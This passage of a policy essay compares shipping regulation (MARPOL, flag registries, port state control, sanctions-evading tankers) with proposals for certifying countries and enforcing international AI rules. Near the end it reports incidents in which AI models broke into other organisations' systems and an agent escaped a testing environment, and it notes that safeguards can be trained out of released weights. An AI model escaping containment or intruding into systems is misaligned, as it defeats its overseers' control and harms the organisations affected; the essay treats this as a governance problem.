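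This part of the shipping regime is closest to California's law on frontier AI, because both hold a company to safety rules it wrote itself. But a ship cannot trade until an outside auditor has approved the company's safety system, and California requires no such approval.

The Code has not stopped managers from blaming their staff. Standard Club's *MARPOL fines in the US*, a ship insurer's guide, notes that when authorities find pollution offences, owners often accuse their engineers of laziness or wilful disobedience. American courts have sometimes punished the owners anyway. In 2011 one guilty owner received a five-year ban from trading to the United States.

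### Why tanker owners obeyed one rule and broke another

*Regime Design Matters*, a 1994 paper by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, compared two sets of rules against the discharge of oil from tankers at sea. After a tanker unloads, about 0.4 percent of its cargo still clings to the tanks. Crews used to wash the tanks with seawater, or fill them with it as ballast, and pump the oily mixture overboard before reaching the next port. An average tanker discharged about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, according to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*.

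The first set of rules limited what a captain could discharge:

- within 50 miles of a coast, nothing that left a visible trace of oil
- farther out, no more than 60 litres of oil per mile
- on any one ballast voyage, no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity

For a ship that carries 100,000 tons, the last limit works out at 6.7 tons instead of 400, a cut of about 98 percent.

The second set concerned equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil from the cargo, which the crew then pumps ashore. MARPOL required large tankers built before 1980 to have either system, those built from 1980 to 1982 to have segregated tanks, and later ones to have both.

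Almost all owners complied with the equipment rules. By the end of 1991, 94 percent of the oldest group of tankers had the equipment MARPOL required, as did 98 percent of each of the newer groups. Compliance with the discharge limits was far worse. In the 1970s, oil companies' surveys suggested that even their own tankers were discharging about three times the limit on total discharges, and independent owners' tankers exceeded it by much more.

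Based on cost alone, one would have expected the opposite. Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, and earned the owner nothing, while careful cleaning procedures could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Part of the explanation is that the saved oil often belonged to oil companies rather than the tanker owners. The oil companies supported the total limit because it made independent tanker owners retain that oil.

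Mitchell attributes most of the difference to who could see a violation and who could act on it. An observer in a plane can photograph a slick but can hardly measure how many litres of oil a ship discharges per mile. Beyond the coastal zone, only the flag state's courts could prosecute. Inspectors in oil-exporting countries could catch a captain who broke the total limit, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its washings. But those countries had little reason to delay the ships that collected their oil.

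Missing equipment was much easier to find. An inspector in any port could check for it, and the port's government could detain the ship, which cost an owner far more than a typical fine. Few ships reached that point, because an owner who wanted a tanker without segregated tanks needed a yard to build it, a classification society to approve it and a flag state to register it. The rules therefore mostly prevented violations, and governments could use existing surveyors and certificates.

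High oil prices may account for some of the crude oil washing, since they gave owners a reason to recover oil, but they cannot account for the segregated tanks, which brought owners no return. Mitchell's earlier paper, *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993), traces the stronger regime to the United States replacing Britain as its main advocate, with more influence over other countries. Shipping states accepted segregated tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which cost even more. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, the United States required double hulls on new tankers calling at its ports, and in 1992 the IMO wrote the requirement into MARPOL (*Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries*, 2022).

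### Regulating an AI model's design

If a tanker makes ten ballast voyages a year for twenty years, its captains have 200 chances to break a discharge limit. Its owner decides only once whether to install segregated tanks, so a rule requiring them gives far fewer chances for violation. The same reasoning favours AI rules that apply before release, such as required safeguards, over rules about how people may use a model, which customers could break millions of times a day.

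But the comparison depends on how easily the safeguard can be inspected and removed. A surveyor can climb into a ballast tank, but nobody can inspect a model's safety so directly, and tests only sample its behaviour. Removing a ballast tank takes a shipyard, while anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. Smaller equipment on ships has a similar weakness. Engineers have bypassed the devices that separate oil from waste water and falsified the records, which is why American courts still hear so many pollution cases.

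Physical safeguards are a closer match for segregated tanks. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying an agent's registration to a credential in the device that runs it. The agent could not copy the credential to another machine, and the authorities could stop the device by revoking the credential. This would cover only devices with the right hardware, so the proposal is to start registration before unregistered agents are in wide use. A treaty could also regulate the security of data centres, which inspectors can visit.

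### Choosing a flag

Because each state sets its own conditions for registration, shipowners can choose the flag whose conditions suit them. Countries with open registries accept foreign-owned ships. *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) describes how Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted many owners after the Second World War with low taxes and light regulation, and how trade unions protested that such countries could not control their fleets.

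| Register, 1 January 2026 | Carrying capacity, million deadweight tons | Share of world fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 18% |
| Panama | 350 | 14% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 13% |

These figures come from UNCTAD, with shares calculated from its world total of 2.5 billion tons. Estimates of the open registries' combined share depend on which registries are included. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho gives more than 70 percent of world tonnage. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping research institute ISL, counts only the ten largest open registries. It also finds only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

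The "genuine link" requirement in Article 91 has done little to restrain this. UNCLOS does not define the term, and in 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states could not challenge a ship's registration on the ground that the link was missing. Guinea had argued that it did not have to recognise the flag of the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Under Article 94, a government that doubts a flag state's control over a ship can report the facts to that state and ask it to investigate.

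Competition for registrations seems to have lowered standards at first. A 1993 European Commission report found that some flag states were failing to make their ships comply with international rules, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*. The large open registries now look much better. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, scores flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and treaty ratification. The five largest open registries each have at most one negative mark, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). Shipowners are not neutral judges of the flags they use, and Lloyd's List reports that European and Canadian port authorities still place Panama on their middle, "grey" list, although Asia-Pacific authorities place it on their best list. But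 registries with bad records now lose customers, because port officials inspect their ships more often.

Some small registries have accepted tankers that evade sanctions. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that their governments are unwilling, rather than unable, to control these ships. A small state can run a responsible registry, as the Marshall Islands does, by having a private company operate it, using good classification societies and being willing to remove bad ships.

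Competition also discourages governments from exceeding the international minimum. When the European Commission revised its rules for flag states, it looked for a version that would not drive shipowners to flags outside the EU, and the member states with the most ships preferred the less disruptive option.

An AI treaty could avoid much of this by assigning each developer to the country where it is headquartered or trains its models. Changing a ship's flag is mostly paperwork, but moving a frontier developer would mean moving researchers and finding new data centres. If developers could instead choose any country willing to certify them, some governments would probably compete for the fees.

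### Auditing the flag states

Ho and colleagues cite the IMO as an example of an international body that monitors whether governments adopt good rules, and note that some such bodies also check enforcement. Since 2016 each member state has had to undergo an IMO audit every seven years. The auditors examine whether the state has passed the necessary laws and enforces them, and how it supervises its classification societies. The audits cover the state's work as a port and coastal state as well as a flag state.

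The IMO (2025) revised the audit procedure in December 2025. Governments must now submit data through an online platform between audits, and the IMO will use the data to decide which states to audit first and what to examine. No one can join a state's audit team without that state's agreement. The state must respond to any findings with a corrective action plan and carry it out within three years of the audit. Other member states see the final report and the plan, but the public sees them only if the audited state consented beforehand. The IMO will also publish a limited chart of how well each state carries out its obligations.

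If a state ignores the IMO's audit findings, the IMO cannot fine it, close its register or cancel its ships' certificates. The EU has more power over its members because the European Commission can start infringement proceedings against a government that breaks EU law. The Commission therefore proposed copying the flag-state parts of the IMO's audit standard into EU law, and the EU adopted the change in 2024.

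## Port state control: inspection by the countries whose ports ships use

Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by officials in the ports where the ships load and unload. A shipowner can choose a ship's flag and classification society, but not these officials, who can stop the ship from leaving until its owner has made it safe. This lets a country enforce the shipping treaties against foreign companies when the flag state has failed to do so.

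### Why a port may inspect a foreign ship

A port is part of its country's territory. Foreign ships generally have no right to enter it (Ryngaert and Ringbom, *Port State Jurisdiction*, 2016). Because a government may refuse a ship entry, it may also set conditions for entry, inspect the ship and prosecute breaches of local law. It could do very little on the high seas, where the ship is under its flag state's authority.

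SOLAS and MARPOL regulate how officials use this power. An officer starts with the ship's certificates and normally accepts them if they are valid. According to IMO's *Port State Control*, the officer should go further only on "clear grounds" for believing that the ship does not match its certificates or that the crew does not know essential procedures. A badly corroded deck or a crew that could not lower a lifeboat would be enough. This rule keeps most inspections short. A port officer often has a few hours, while a classification society's surveyor may spend days or weeks with a ship in dry dock.

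Ships gain no advantage in port from being registered in a country that hasn't joined a treaty. Under the European agreement on port inspections, printed in the Dutch government's official journal, Officiële Bekendmakingen (1996), they receive "no more favourable treatment" than other ships. If a ship has no SOLAS certificate because its flag state never joined SOLAS, the officer checks the ship itself against the SOLAS standards. The shipping treaties let ships from non-member countries trade if they meet the rules, whereas the Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with most non-members.

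Port states have some power over what a ship did before it arrived. Article 218 of UNCLOS lets them prosecute illegal discharges on the high seas. Many port states find it easier to prosecute an offence committed in port, such as presenting a false record of how the crew disposed of oil. Ryngaert and Ringbom note that other governments have protested surprisingly little about this.

They also point out that a government can justify refusing entry more easily than imposing a fine, because the ship has no right to enter, even though refusal by several countries at once usually costs the owner more. The main legal limit comes from trade law. A flag state could complain to the World Trade Organization that a port rule restricts trade, though exceptions may protect a rule that carries out an international agreement and does not favour local business.

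### One inspection, from selection to release

Suppose a 15-year-old oil tanker registered in Liberia is due at a British port. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025) sets out Britain's procedure.

A database that Britain shares with its neighbours rates every ship as high, standard or low risk and recalculates the rating daily. The rating depends on the ship's type, age and inspection record, and on the records of its flag state, its classification society and the company that operates it. A high-risk ship is due for inspection six months after its last inspection anywhere in the region, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36. Some events, such as a collision on the way into port, lead to an inspection regardless of this schedule. Harbour pilots must also report apparent defects,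 and crew members can complain in confidence.

If the tanker is due for inspection, an officer boards it, checks the certificates and confirms that the crew has corrected any faults from the last inspection. The officer then looks over the bridge, deck, engine room and living quarters. For many ships the inspection ends there. Tankers more than 12 years old get an expanded inspection with a longer list of checks, even if they appear to be in good condition, and cannot leave until it is finished.

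The officer records each fault as a deficiency, and the crew can often correct minor ones without delaying the voyage. If a fault is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the agency detains the ship or stops the dangerous operation. It informs the flag state and, where appropriate, the classification society, and charges the owner for the inspection. The owner can appeal and claim compensation, but has to prove the loss.

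The tanker may sail once the owner has removed the hazard. If the port has no suitable repair yard, the agency can let the ship go to the nearest suitable yard. A ship that never arrives there may not enter any port in the region until the owner proves that the ship meets the rules.

Repeated detentions also lead to a ban. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second at least 12 and the third at least 24, and a further detention excludes the ship permanently. Selling the ship or changing its flag does not cancel a ban. For a third ban to end, the ship must have a flag with a good record, certificates from a recognised classification society and an operating company whose other ships do well in inspections.

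### How countries came to share the work

European maritime authorities first agreed to cooperate on inspections in The Hague in 1978, mainly to check crews' living and working conditions. That March, just before the agreement was due to take effect, the supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and caused a huge oil spill. The outcry led governments to negotiate a broader agreement that also covered safety and pollution, according to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, published by the International Association of Ports and Harbors. Authorities from fourteen countries signed the new agreement in Paris in January 1982.

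The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) now has 27 members, which cover Canada and most of coastal Europe. It suspended Russia in May 2022. The Paris MoU is easy to change because it is a voluntary agreement between government agencies rather than a treaty, and the power to detain ships comes from each country's own law. *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, published by the Paris MoU, records a 46th amendment in May 2025. But an authority can join only if it has enough trained inspectors and its country has ratified the main shipping treaties.

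The IMO encouraged other regions to copy the arrangement, and there are now nine such agreements. Asia-Pacific authorities signed the Tokyo MOU in December 1993, and it has 22 members. The US Coast Guard runs its own system.

Sharing results makes each inspection more useful. An officer in Hamburg can see that Rotterdam inspected a ship last month and inspect a different one instead. Until 2011 each Paris member tried to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports, whatever their condition. Since then the members have chosen ships by risk and divided the region's inspections among themselves, with each country taking what a Council of the EU document calls its "fair share".

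The Paris MOU's database, THETIS, is in Lisbon, and the Tokyo MOU's is in Moscow. The link between them is suspended. Russia remains a full member of the Tokyo MOU, and its officers carried out 869 of that region's inspections in 2025.

| 2025 | Paris MoU | Tokyo MOU |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Inspections that found deficiencies | 9,879 (60%) | 23,230 (65%) |
| Detentions | 688 | 1,255 |
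| Detentions as a share of inspections | 4.18% | 3.53% |
| The same share in 2024 | 4.03% | 3.71% |
| The same share in 2019 | 2.99% | 3.13% |

These figures come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. Tokyo members carried out more inspections than in any earlier year and reached about 66 percent of the ships that visited the region. Both detention rates are higher than before the pandemic. The Paris MoU could not trace its increase to any one kind of fault. Ships may be in worse condition, but the rate would also rise if inspectors got better at selecting risky ships.

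### How the Paris formula ranks flags

Every year the Paris MoU puts flags on a white, grey or black list based on their ships' detentions over the previous three years. The current lists are valid from 1 July 2026 to 6 July 2027, according to Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List*, and cover flags whose ships had at least 30 inspections.

The formula takes 7 percent as the acceptable rate of detention. It then asks whether a flag's record differs from that rate by more than chance would explain. If *N* is the number of inspections, *p* is 0.07 and *z* is 1.645 (the value for 95 percent certainty), the two limits are:

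- black to grey: *Np* + 0.5 + *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))
- grey to white: *Np* − 0.5 − *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

The 0.5 adjusts for detentions coming in whole numbers. For a flag with 100 inspections, *Np* is 7. The square root of 100 × 0.07 × 0.93 is 2.55, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 4.2. The upper limit is therefore 7 + 0.5 + 4.2 = 11.7, and the lower limit is 7 − 0.5 − 4.2 = 2.3. A flag with 2 or fewer detentions is white, one with 3 to 11 is grey, and one with 12 or more is black.

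The Paris MoU grades flags on the black list by repeating the calculation with acceptable detention rates of 10, 13 and 16 percent. For 100 inspections, the upper limits are 15.4, 19.0 and 22.5 detentions, so a flag with 12 to 15 detentions is medium risk and one with 23 or more is very high risk.

| Flag, 2023–2025 | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | White below | Black above | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
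| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408.5 | 476.2 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 368.9 | 433.4 | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | 8.6 | 22.0 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4.2 | 15.1 | Black |

South Korea has a lower detention rate than Panama but a worse ranking, because its ships had only 219 inspections, too few for the formula to rule out luck. Panama's ships had so many inspections that their 5.9 percent detention rate is clearly below the 7 percent standard, and Panama moved up from the grey list in July 2026. The standard is generous, since the average for all flags over the three years was about 4 percent. The white list has 40 flags and the black list only ten.

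The Paris MoU will replace the formula on 6 July 2027. Its *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes the new method for classification societies, which it says is consistent with the one for flags. A detention rate below the average will count as high performance, a rate from the average up to twice the average as medium, and a rate of twice the average or more as low. If the Paris MoU applied this method to flags' 2023–2025 records, Panama and Liberia would both be medium. The Tokyo MOU also uses the present formula, but already calls its lists high, medium and low. It will adopt the new method in January 2028.

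### What a poor flag costs a good ship

The database adds points for each risk and treats a ship with five or more as high risk. Under the Paris rules, a bulk carrier gets two points for its type and one more if it is over 12 years old. An old bulk carrier with no other problems therefore has three points under a white flag, which makes it a standard risk, due for three inspections in three years. The same ship under a flag such as Cameroon's gets two more points, which makes it high risk and due for six inspections in that time.

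Owners of excellent ships lose more inspection-free time under a weaker flag than owners of worse ships do. To count as low risk, a ship needs both a good record of its own and a white flag that has undergone an IMO audit. A new, faultless ship under a grey flag is due for inspection every 12 months, but under an audited white flag it could go 36 months between inspections.

The direct cost of extra inspections is modest. If an inspection takes half a day and a ship earns $20,000 a day, three extra inspections cost its owner $30,000 over three years. More inspections also raise the chance that an officer finds a reason to detain the ship, which could cost the owner more, through a week's lost income and a repair bill. Under the EU's 2009 directive on port inspections, a ship with a blacklisted flag loses access to EU ports after a third detention within 36 months, and one with a grey-listed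 flag after a third within 24 months. Ships with white-listed flags are exempt. Inspection results are published, so charterers can also refuse a ship with a poor record, and insurers can refuse it or charge more to cover it.

These costs helped push the large open registries to improve. They have less effect on a registry that earns its fees from ships no other registry will accept.

Port state control puts some pressure directly on companies. The Paris risk profile includes a score for the operating company, so one neglected ship can lead to more inspections of the company's other ships. Since January 2026 the Tokyo MOU has published quarterly lists of the companies that do best and worst.

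### Do inspections make ships safer?

In *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008), Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied 4,080 inspections by the Swedish authorities between 1996 and 2001. They estimated that ships had 63 percent fewer deficiencies at their next inspection than at the one before.

The inspection may not have caused all of this fall. An officer who finds 15 faults may have caught the ship at its worst, or been unusually strict, and either way the next count would probably be lower. The owners of the worst ships may also have stopped sending them to Sweden, so those ships would have no second inspection to compare. And a crew can learn to fix what inspectors look at without making the ship much safer.

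Accidents are a better measure. In a 2007 paper in *Marine Policy*, Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses combined about 183,000 inspections from several regions with records of accidents between 1999 and 2004. They used regression models to adjust for differences between ships, such as age, size, type and flag, and estimated that an inspection reduced the probability of a very serious accident, such as the loss of the ship, by about 5 percent.

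Here the selection problem works in the other direction, because officers choose ships that look dangerous. Inspected ships might have more accidents than others even if every inspection made the ship safer. The models can correct for a ship's age or flag, but not for a rumour about its owner that an officer heard from a pilot, so the true effect could be larger than 5 percent.

*Estimated Incident Cost Savings in Shipping Due to Inspections* (2011), by Knapp, Govert Bijwaard and Christiaan Heij, put the average saving from avoided accidents at very roughly $70,000 to $190,000 per inspection, depending on the assumptions. The median was much lower because a small number of risky ships accounted for most of the benefit. This supports choosing which ships to inspect by risk, and suggests that even a small reduction in accidents can justify a few hours of an officer's time.

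*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* claims that the accident rate has fallen in close correlation with the detention rate, and that this proves the system's success. This is weak evidence, because newer ships and better navigation equipment would reduce both rates even if inspections had no effect.

Together, the studies make it likely that inspections improve ships, though they affect recorded faults far more than accidents. A campaign in late 2025 showed one reason for the difference. Paris and Tokyo MoU officers checked the systems that treat ballast water to prevent the spread of invasive species. Paris MoU (2026) reported that most ships had the right documents, but that equipment often did not work properly or crews did not know how to use it. An AI company's written safety procedures could be just as unreliable as evidence of what its staff do.

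The IMO's latest inspection procedures put more weight on practice. *IMO activates new port inspection protocols* (The Manila Times, 2026) reports that since January 2026 inspectors have been able to detain a ship solely because its crew is unfamiliar with essential systems.

### Strict and lenient ports

Officers in different places do not apply the rules equally strictly. In another study, from 2009, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff analysed 26,515 inspections in the Indian Ocean region between 2002 and 2006. They attributed 40 percent of the explained differences in detention to the ship's age, 31 percent to its classification society and 17 percent to the place of inspection. Ideally, the place of inspection would explain almost none of the differences once the models had allowed for the condition of the ships.

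Differences between regions are harder to interpret. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) records 8,999 safety examinations and a detention rate of 0.85 percent, about a fifth of the Paris MoU rate. American officers might be more lenient, but the United States also prosecutes owners aggressively, which may keep substandard ships away.

An owner who expects trouble in one region can send the ship to another, because each regional ban applies only in that region's ports. The records of some flags are consistent with this. Ships registered in Sierra Leone had 172 inspections in the Paris region over three years, and 6 percent led to detention. Tokyo MOU's *Flag Performance List* shows 1,197 inspections in the Tokyo region, with a detention rate of 14 percent. The flag is therefore rated grey in Paris and low-performing in Tokyo. But these are mostly different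 ships, and many may work in Asia for commercial reasons, so the figures do not prove that owners are avoiding Europe.

Owners also change a ship's identity. In 2025 the Tokyo MOU listed 52 ships that had been detained three or more times in twelve months. One of them, the *Gold Spring*, appears under the flags of both Sierra Leone and São Tomé and Príncipe, with a different company each time. Inspectors could still recognise it because a ship keeps the same seven-digit IMO number for life.

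Some governments are reluctant to be strict because a port that detains many ships may lose business to its neighbour. The Paris system reduces the temptation to be lenient by giving each member a quota of inspections and letting all members see the results, but it cannot make officers inspect ships thoroughly.

### Tankers that stay away

A country can inspect only the ships that enter its ports. Since late 2022, when Western governments barred their companies from helping to ship Russian crude oil sold above a set price, a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers has grown up to carry oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela despite sanctions. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho reports that the insurer Allianz put the shadow fleet at about 600 tankers in 2025, or 17 percent of the world's tanker fleet, and linked it to more than 50 incidents. Other estimates are higher because they count any tanker that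 has carried sanctioned oil.

These ships can load in Russia, pass through the Baltic and the Channel without stopping, and unload in India or China. Some transfer oil to another tanker at sea. The countries at each end want the trade, and European governments have little power to stop the ships on the way because a ship with a valid flag has a right of passage through other countries' waters.

Large registries such as Panama and Liberia have removed some of these tankers at the request of governments that impose sanctions. Many owners then moved their ships to small registries. A company in the United Arab Emirates operates Gabon's registry, which was the world's fastest-growing by tonnage in 2024. The EU and Britain imposed sanctions on that company in July 2025, but Cavalcanti de Mello Filho found its operations apparently unchanged several months later. Comoros, by contrast, took the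 job of issuing certificates back from private operators.

Other tankers fly false flags, meaning that the country they name never registered them or that the registry is a fraud. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group in Helsinki, counted 113 tankers that carried Russian oil under a false flag in the first nine months of 2025. Port inspection depends on paperwork that these ships lack, so inspectors have no flag state to inform and no genuine certificate to check. A falsely flagged ship is also stateless and loses the legal protection of a flag, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that any country may enforce its laws against it.

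In April 2025, Estonia's navy stopped the tanker *Kiwala*, which claimed to be registered in Djibouti. Inspectors found about 40 deficiencies, and Estonia released the ship after about two weeks. In September, French forces boarded the same tanker off Saint-Nazaire. By then it was called *Boracay* and claimed to be registered in Benin, and it was soon at sea again. When Estonia tried to stop another tanker, the *Jaguar*, in May 2025, Russia sent a fighter jet that entered Estonian airspace.

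Enforcement at sea became more forceful that winter. In December 2025 the United States seized the *Skipper*, a tanker off Venezuela that was falsely flying Guyana's flag. In January 2026 it seized the *Marinera*, which had switched to the Russian flag while American ships pursued it. The same month France diverted the tanker *Grinch*, sailing from Murmansk, and held it for about three weeks until its owner paid a penalty of several million euros.

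Governments have also tried to close ports to these ships. By December 2025 the EU had banned almost 600 vessels from its ports and barred European companies from serving them. The port ban alone has little effect on tankers that were not going to Europe, but losing European insurance and repairs makes them more expensive to run. Pressure on ports outside Europe may matter more. In January 2025 the operator of the main ports in China's Shandong province told them to refuse tankers under American sanctions, and in September the Indian company Adani barred tankers under Western sanctions from its ports. These bans are not safety inspections, and they don't cover every port in either country.

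The inspection bodies can do less. In October 2025 the Tokyo MOU's committee agreed to adopt measures against ships with fraudulent flags or certificates. In May 2026 the Paris MoU decided to write guidance on how officers should handle such ships, and acknowledged that port inspection is inherently limited when ships avoid its members' ports.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes a legal remedy for tankers whose registration is genuine. If a flag state is clearly unwilling to control its ships, other countries could refuse to recognise its exclusive authority over them, which would allow those countries to act against the ships at sea. The ships would keep their nationality. He believes this is compatible with the *Saiga* judgment, which concerned the registration itself. It would be hard to prove that a government is unwilling rather than careless, and he suggests that other countries might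 still have to contact the flag state before they act.

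## Certifying countries and closing markets to uncertified AI

Port inspection works because a ship has to enter a port to earn money. The fullest proposal for an AI treaty that follows the shipping model uses access to a country's market instead of access to its ports. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries that regulate AI adequately, rather than certifying companies or models. Members would bar imports of AI from uncertified countries and of any goods whose supply chains contain that AI. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

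The proposal leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expected agreements on military AI to take longer.

### What a country would have to do

To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the IAIO's standards into its own law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, its regulator would license:

- any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^24 operations
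- any company that trains models on a large scale
- any data centre above a set size, for example 1,000 specialised chips

A developer would have to describe its data, hardware and training methods to the regulator before training began. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, so those developers would struggle to find anywhere to train.

The IAIO would also judge whether the country could enforce these laws. This idea comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' controls on money laundering against 11 practical outcomes. It publishes grey and black lists of countries with weak controls. A small country without its own experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still have to punish offenders itself.

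Shipping has no real equivalent of this certificate. The IMO audits flag states, but a bad audit does not by itself bar their ships from foreign ports. Aviation comes closer, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international standards and can bar all airlines from a country whose regulator does not from operating in the United States.

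Few countries could pass a demanding test for AI now. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that most had set up institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents or for controlling how companies deploy models. If the IAIO began with strict standards, it would certify so few countries that members would have to stop much of their trade in AI, but under lenient standards a certificate would be weak evidence that a country's AI was safe.

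### Why certify countries?

One reason is secrecy. To find out whether a frontier model is safe, an inspector may need to know how the developer trained it, and governments fear that international inspectors would pass this knowledge to rivals. Under the proposal, each company would deal with its own national regulator, which would deal with the IAIO and serve as what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall". National regulators could also act faster than a body that had to refer violations to the UN Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does.

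The firewall would not protect every secret, because the IAIO would need some technical knowledge to write its standards. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, a model trained with 10^23 operations could do what used to take 10^24, so the licensing threshold should fall by the same factor. But if the American government explained why the threshold should fall, it would reveal to other countries that the method existed.

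Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a standard without giving its reasons, although other members might then be less willing to adopt it. The IAIO could also handle national intelligence as the IAEA does, by letting only a few staff see it, under confidentiality agreements. Trager and colleagues accept that neither measure would fully solve the problem.

Secrecy also has a drawback. The IAIO would know about companies mostly through their regulators, so the US and Chinese governments would have to rely on each other's regulators for information about each other's developers. Some governments might want to check for themselves, as the FAA does, and the proposal allows this.

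### Making enforcement a condition of membership

Trade sanctions often fail because they hurt the country that imposes them. If France stops buying from a country that breaks the rules, French customers lose a product, while every other country shares the benefit of the pressure, so each government would rather leave sanctions to others.

Trager and colleagues would therefore make applying the trade restrictions a condition of certification, after some notice. A member that kept buying uncertified AI would lose its certificate and, with it, access to other members' markets. Members would then punish outsiders by default. Governments that wanted to spare an outsider would have to agree to change the rules, so the difficulty of acting together would now help keep the restrictions in place.

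A hypothetical country that would lose $1 billion a year by giving up uncertified AI, and that sells $5 billion a year of AI products to other members, has good reason to comply. But if the largest members leave and its sales to the rest fall to $800 million, it would do better to give up its certificate and buy uncertified AI. Its departure would then shrink the market for the remaining members. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could set off a series of departures.

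They also suggest that a small group of countries could start the arrangement and admit others later. This would make agreement easier, but a small group could offer outsiders only a small market. If the United States stayed out, the members would also have to give up most of the world's leading models.

### The objection from trade law

A ban on imports from uncertified countries could be challenged at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on the same grounds as a strict port rule. Trager and colleagues answer that WTO exceptions cover measures necessary to protect life, health or essential security, and that WTO rules favour restrictions based on international standards, which the IAIO would supply.

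A WTO panel would probably still apply a "necessity test". It would consider:

- how important the aim is
- how much the ban contributes to it
- how far the ban restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available

Trager and colleagues think the controls would be lawful if they effectively reduced the risks from AI, so the legal case depends partly on whether the controls work in practice. If a government barred companies from buying a hosted model while anyone could download an equally dangerous one, it would struggle to show that the ban did much for safety.

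### Selling a hosted model

Governments can check a ship when it docks, but a customer can use a model over a network, or copy it and run it on another machine, so governments would need other places to check. The most obvious is the sale of a hosted service, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers pay to use it. A government can act against the seller's accounts, contracts and income, and the seller can cut off a customer at any time.

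The European Union already uses this power. Its AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU and those whose AI systems produce output that organisations there use (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to fix problems. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

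The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). No other enforcement has been reported so far, so nobody knows yet whether the Commission would take a leading American model off the European market.

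An early case exposed a limit of this approach. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents in the summer of 2026 in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. OpenAI's agent had escaped from a testing environment, and a law about products on the market is poorly suited to accidents during testing. Regulators also may not hear about such accidents directly, whereas a port authority knows when a ship has arrived. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

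The Commission also has to build a case against each company or model. With certification, it could refuse every model from an uncertified country without investigating any of them. That would be simpler but would punish a careful developer for its government's failings.

The proposal would let members withhold models, as well as chips, from uncertified countries, but sellers can also be deceived about who is buying. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google legally supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. It also says Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make nearly 29 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is an average of fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, which might not stand out from ordinary business use.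 Anthropic said the purpose was distillation, or training one model on another's output. If the accusation is right, a company can acquire some of a model's abilities through a service meant only to sell access to them.

### Using a model inside another product

The proposal would also cover products in which companies embed AI models, such as customer-service systems and delivery apps. These products are hard to check because some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

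The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products without disclosing its origin.

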